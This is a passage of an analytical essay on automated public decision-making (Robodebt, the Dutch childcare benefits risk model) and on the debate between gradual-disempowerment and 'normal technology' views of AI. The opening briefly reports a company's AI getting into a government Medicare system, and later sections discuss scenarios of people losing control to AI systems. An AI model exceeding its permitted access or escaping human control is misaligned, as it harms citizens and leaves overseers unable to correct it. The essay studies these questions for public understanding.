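Responsibility for an act includes telling the people it affects. The Australian government didn't learn of the Medicare breach until September, about three months afterwards, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes messages that revealed further delays in Canberra. Agency law requires an agent to inform its principal, but here the people who most needed to know were third parties. The company running the agent could be required to notify them within a set time of discovering a breach, whether or not anyone intended it or could have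 predicted it.

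## Effects on public institutions and political power

In the Medicare case, a company's AI got into a government's system. Governments also run their own software to award benefits, collect taxes and issue fines, and citizens can't switch to another tax office if theirs treats them badly. Much of this software follows fixed rules to do work that used to rely on officials' judgement.

### From officials to system designers

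The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal with citizens in person and have considerable freedom in applying the rules. He argued in 1980 that their daily decisions effectively become public policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over such work in two areas of Dutch government.

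Decisions about student grants gradually passed from officials to computers. Officials once judged every application individually. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept whatever the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves.

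| | Street-level agency | Screen-level agency | System-level agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's part in each case | Full | Partial | None |
| Role of computers | Supporting | Leading | Decisive |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Officials' freedom under the law | Ample | Little | None |

Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera recorded the speed, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

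Officials used to decide what each vague term in the law meant, but this job passed to the designers who turned the law into software. For example, the designers converted the rules on students' travel expenses into a formula, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A mistake in the formula affected everyone it covered, whereas an official who misread the rules would have affected only some students.

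Fixed rules also had advantages. An official could notice who came by car, but the computer couldn't take this into account. Research cited by Bovens and Zouridis found that decisions complied with the law much better when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. Experiments on automation have found something similar.

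Bovens and Zouridis add that some laws are much easier to automate than others. A law of the form "if this, then that" translates more readily into a program than one that sets a goal and lists the interests an official must weigh. This is close to the difference between an instruction and a goal, and it suggests that decision-making systems could take over kinds of official work that ordinary software did not.

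### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme followed a simple formula. According to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed it to save money. The scheme began in 2015 and aimed to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It used a method called income averaging to compare the income people had reported with tax office data.

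The method fails because benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, while the tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Suppose someone earns $26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. The formula spreads the earnings over all 26 fortnights:

26,000 / 26 = 1,000

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
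| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $550 |

Suppose for simplicity that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only $100, so the formula calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or a total debt of $5,850, for a person who owes nothing. Averaging also understates the person's earnings from July to December, but this doesn't reduce the debt because they claimed no benefits then.

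The error disappears if someone earns the same amount all year, but this is unlikely for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

An average of someone's income can be a good reason to ask them about it, but Robodebt treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise, which might mean finding payslips from five years earlier. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

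Under the Robodebt scheme, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. It wrongfully recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with the victims in 2020.

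In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that people knew from the start that the scheme conflicted with social security law (Schneider, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. There was little sign of a responsibility gap, because the formula had no discretion and people chose to treat its result as proof and to carry on after the warnings.

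### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Some agencies have moved beyond fixed rules. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) describe public organisations that apply data science to decide how to use their resources and when to intervene. The Dutch tax authority, for example, trained a risk model on past childcare benefit applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

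Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials didn't learn why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

The model's score only informed officials' decisions, though it could matter a great deal to a family, much as SCHUFA's score did to a borrower. The worst harm came from what officials did next. Under a very strict reading of the law, a parent who had received 10,000 euros but couldn't prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share could have to repay all of it. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Investigators had also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected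 particular childcare agencies, so the model can't have caused all of the harm.

| | Robodebt's formula | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Wrong income when earnings vary | Unequal suspicion of different groups |
| What people could contest | The debt, if they still had records | The repayment, but hardly their selection |
| Explanation | One line of arithmetic | Officials themselves didn't have one |

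Anyone could find Robodebt's error by working through a single case by hand. Unequal scrutiny of different groups is harder to find because each check may look reasonable by itself, and it can also reinforce itself. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 5% in each group contain mistakes. If officials check 1,000 applications from the first group and 200 from the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A new model trained on these results that counts unchecked applications as correct would then predict five times as many mistakes in the first group.

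Bovens and Zouridis recommended that agencies publish their decision rules so that citizens could check them and challenge them in court. But a simple rule did not protect people from Robodebt, which ran for more than four years even though its averaging rule was short and easy to explain. People also need someone with the authority to make an exception. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses for this purpose, but the Dutch law on these benefits had no general one until 2020, eighteen years after their article.

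Replacing the formula with a language model wouldn't necessarily help people with unusual circumstances. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi point out in *AI as social technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations. The model may also give no sign that a case is rare. A fixed rule fails the same way each time, which makes its failures easier to trace.

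### Gradual disempowerment

Both governments eventually had to answer to courts, parliaments and the press. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would keep governments answerable if they no longer needed people to do their work. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
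2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting, and they supply labour and thought that the systems can't do without.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for instance, and the new law can make it wealthier.
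6. If enough of these systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the second and third steps to states. Governments need taxes from people's work, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. If most taxes came from AI companies, this reason would weaken. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, whereas automated forces might do neither. Officials and judges also soften the law when they apply it. In Robodebt, a small-scale example of what can happen without them, no official had to look at a person's file and agree that the debt was real.

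The speed cameras and the Robodebt formula show that ordinary tools can replace people in some government work. But nobody could write instructions for everything a good police officer or judge does, so the prediction that a state could do without people altogether depends on systems that choose actions.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could make up for lost wages but make the political problem worse. People could buy what they need, but they would depend on the government for their money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

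The argument depends heavily on its second step, and in particular on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has plenty of oil and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, so its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of money, not that a country could easily build them afterwards. Pensioners also have considerable political influence in many countries, although most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that developed when states needed nearly everyone.

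Another objection is that bureaucracies and companies have long been taking power away from ordinary people without AI. Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, answered in an online discussion that these institutions still have to keep some people healthy and content enough to run them, which gives those people bargaining power. The paper argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Duvenaud accepted that it might be, but worried that competition would still push everyone towards bad outcomes.

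### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They call AI a tool, meaning something that people can and should control. In this sense, even the refund agent, which chooses its own actions, could be a tool.

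Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction is that AI's largest effects will take decades, because new methods first have to become products, and then people and organisations have to adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give language models as an example of a method and AI code editors as an example of a product. Each stage has limits on speed that a better model doesn't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep most of the control during this time, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could do more harm than good.

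Slow change is a good argument against predictions of a sudden takeover, but a weaker one against the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, which is also gradual. Whether institutions use the extra time matters more. Robodebt gives some support to both sides. The courts and a public inquiry did their jobs, but it took more than four years to stop a scheme based on one line of arithmetic, and the government had to repay most of the money after people had suffered.

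The two sides also disagree about who decides whether people stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, so all can end up with less control even if each chooses sensibly. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future and emphasise the role of institutions. An institution that can bind all the competitors would remove some of the pressure within a country, for example through a law requiring a person to decide benefit appeals, but it would do little about competition between armies.

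### The debate in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main claim but now put more weight on reform. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

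In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They describe institutions as an important source of stability but say they need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. This brings them a little closer to Kulveit and colleagues, who also hold that today's institutions won't be good enough as they are. The two groups still disagree about whether reform can keep up.

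Rapid progress in AI models doesn't by itself refute the view that AI is a normal technology. When a disappointing model won people over to this view in 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that they might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model shouldn't make people abandon it. The speed at which hospitals, courts and tax offices hand decisions over to AI would be better evidence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right but calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong".

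Gradual disempowerment has met criticism from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, in which every feedback loop makes matters worse. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what happens. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing their jobs or their vote might likewise lead people to organise long before AI could replace them. Jedlička calls a sharp break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

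This is a fair criticism, because Kulveit and colleagues say much more about why resistance would be difficult than about who would resist. But resistance needs some power behind it. A strike works because an employer needs the workers, and the third step of the argument is that this need may fade. If so, Jedlička's point is strongest for the years before AI can do most of the work, when resistance could change the outcome. Later, it might fail. Jedlička claims only that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, not that people would win.

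### Harari's claim that AI is an agent

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has taken a similar argument to a much larger audience. In his book *Nexus* (2024) and in many talks since, he argues that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself, whereas a knife can't decide whom to cut and a printing press can't decide what to print. He expects AI to gain power less through robot armies than through office work, as systems decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place.

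One of Harari's main examples is Myanmar, where Facebook's recommendation system spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the violence of 2016 and 2017. The company had given the system the goal of keeping people engaged, and the system learned that outrage did this. Harari argues that the system selected which posts millions of people would see, a choice that newspaper editors used to make. He doesn't deny the guilt of the people who wrote the hateful posts.

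Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should view large models mainly as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. In a later essay, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat these models as if they were becoming self-motivated agents. They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also process information on a huge scale and can be indifferent or hostile to individuals. People have long spoken of markets and bureaucracies as if they had intentions, too.

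The comparison is useful, but it doesn't reduce the danger to citizens, since a bureaucracy without intentions of its own can still ruin someone's life. It is also compatible with much of Harari's claim. The recommendation system in Myanmar seems to have selected posts to pursue a goal, even though Facebook set that goal. Farrell and Shalizi's objection applies to the idea of AI with its own motives. Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on that idea, because in their scenario companies and governments hand work over to AI, each for its own reasons, and no AI system has to seek power.
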